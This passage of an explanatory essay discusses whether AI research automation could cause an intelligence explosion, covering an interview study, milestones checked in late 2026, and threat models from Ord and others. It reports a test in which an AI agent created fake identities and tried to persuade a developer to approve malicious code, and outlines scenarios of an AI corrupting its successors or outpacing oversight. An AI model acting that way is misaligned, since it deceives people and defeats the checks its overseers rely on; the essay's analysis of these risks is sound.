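Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that do research by themselves. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but sixteen expressed some doubt about explosive growth because of technical limits. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder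 to automate.

The interviews are more useful as a record of people's reasons than for these numbers, which can't be read as a poll of the profession. The team invited 182 people, so about six in seven are missing, and people worried about the subject may have been more willing to talk. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through recommendations and contacts made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first author developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude to sort the interviewees' positions on some questions.

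Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Each group had explanations for the other's view. One company researcher had seen several years of confident objections turn out false. A professor said that in academia, people who don't criticise seem not to know enough, and a student feared that anyone who raised the subject would be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical interviewees said that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Some company researchers added that firm believers often leave academia to join the leading companies.

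The interviewees also named milestones that would make them take rapid acceleration more seriously. A little over a year later, it is possible to check some of them:

| Milestone named in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Probably close or passed: Google's Antigravity 2.0 can build an operating system by itself for under $1,000 |
| AI completes software tasks that take a person 40 hours, half the time | Probably close or passed: the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 11 hours at 80 per cent success, and it would be longer at 50 per cent |
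| AI proposes a new training method and shows that it works on a large model | Partly: an OpenAI researcher credited Codex with key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Someone measures directly how much AI speeds up research at a leading company | Partly: METR did so at Anthropic, with wide uncertainty |
| AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | Not shown: Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure, but METR found only about a doubling of progress |

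So the people who named the easier milestones should now think an explosion more likely than they did. But none of these milestones is itself an explosion. One interviewee, a forecaster at a non-profit organisation, saw this problem with "red lines", thresholds that would trigger action by governments. He said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the explosion people are worried about. What matters is whether returns are above 1, which is hard to measure. Ten thousand correct lines of code are easy to count, but only loosely connected to those returns. Several milestones checked together would be better evidence than any one of them.

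### What the difference means for catastrophic risk

Some critics think talk of a singularity distracts from the harm AI is already doing. According to Live Science, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the idea of conscious machines is a tactic to promote commercial products. Jackson would rather companies concentrate on governing the systems they deploy. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, and they warn that drastic restrictions justified by speculative scenarios could also do harm.

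The paper is right that many failures have ordinary remedies. If Crowcroft's account of the Hugging Face break-in is correct, better network security would have stopped it, and the case for better security doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence. But an accident with an ordinary cause can still be serious. In a test run by Britain's AI Security Institute with unusually few restrictions, an Anthropic agent created fake identities and tried to talk a real software developer into approving malicious code. The agent didn't need a will of its own or runaway self-improvement to try this. Axios reports no known harm.

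*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that the danger from an AI system depends on what it can do compared with people's ability to understand, restrict and interrupt it. A catastrophe doesn't require machines that beat people at everything or hate them. An AI that is mediocre at most things can be hard to control if banks, power companies and armies all depend on it. The paper also argues that evidence for one step isn't evidence for a whole disaster. Anyone who claims that a break-in could lead to human extinction has to explain why nobody managed to intervene, and then why nobody survived or recovered.

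Ord lists four dangers of recursive self-improvement, and none of them needs an infinite curve:

- AI capabilities may speed up more than safety research, careful deliberation and society's ability to respond.
- One AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors.
- Each new model may be such a large jump that society has no chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones.
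- The leading AI may pull so far ahead that its owner takes everything.

A sustained doubling of the pace of progress would be enough to create most of these dangers. A rival six months behind the leader would then be behind by what used to be a year's progress. The second danger requires no acceleration, only an AI with enough influence over the training of the next one. Ord suggests that such dangers might justify close monitoring, a limit on monthly capability gains, or compulsory pauses at certain capability levels.

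Noah Smith concluded in Noahpinion in November that people are arguing about the wrong thing. In about three years, AI went from failing to add numbers reliably to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years if it just keeps improving at this pace. He finds it hard to see why an explosion would be more dangerous than that, or how people would tell the two apart.

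He also thinks that slowing AI down makes sense only if there is no explosion. If there is a threshold at which AI takes off, halving the speed of progress would only postpone the explosion, say from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Once it began, safety research would immediately fall behind. He thinks only a complete halt could prevent an explosion, and he doesn't believe people could manage one.

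The first half of his argument is convincing. In the second half, he treats an explosion as a single moment, before or after which people can do nothing. Ord's analysis of generation times makes that doubtful. If every round of improvement takes at least a month, people have a month to test each new system and decide whether to continue. Two or five extra years could also be very valuable if safety researchers used them to find better methods.

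The difference between fast progress and a runaway does matter for that kind of oversight, because it determines how long an inspection remains useful. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. If a company needs a year to build each successor, inspectors working at that speed can report on the current model with most of the year to spare, but if each round takes a month, two more generations will have appeared before the report is finished. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so METR was already struggling to keep up, even though it estimated that progress was only about twice as fast as before.
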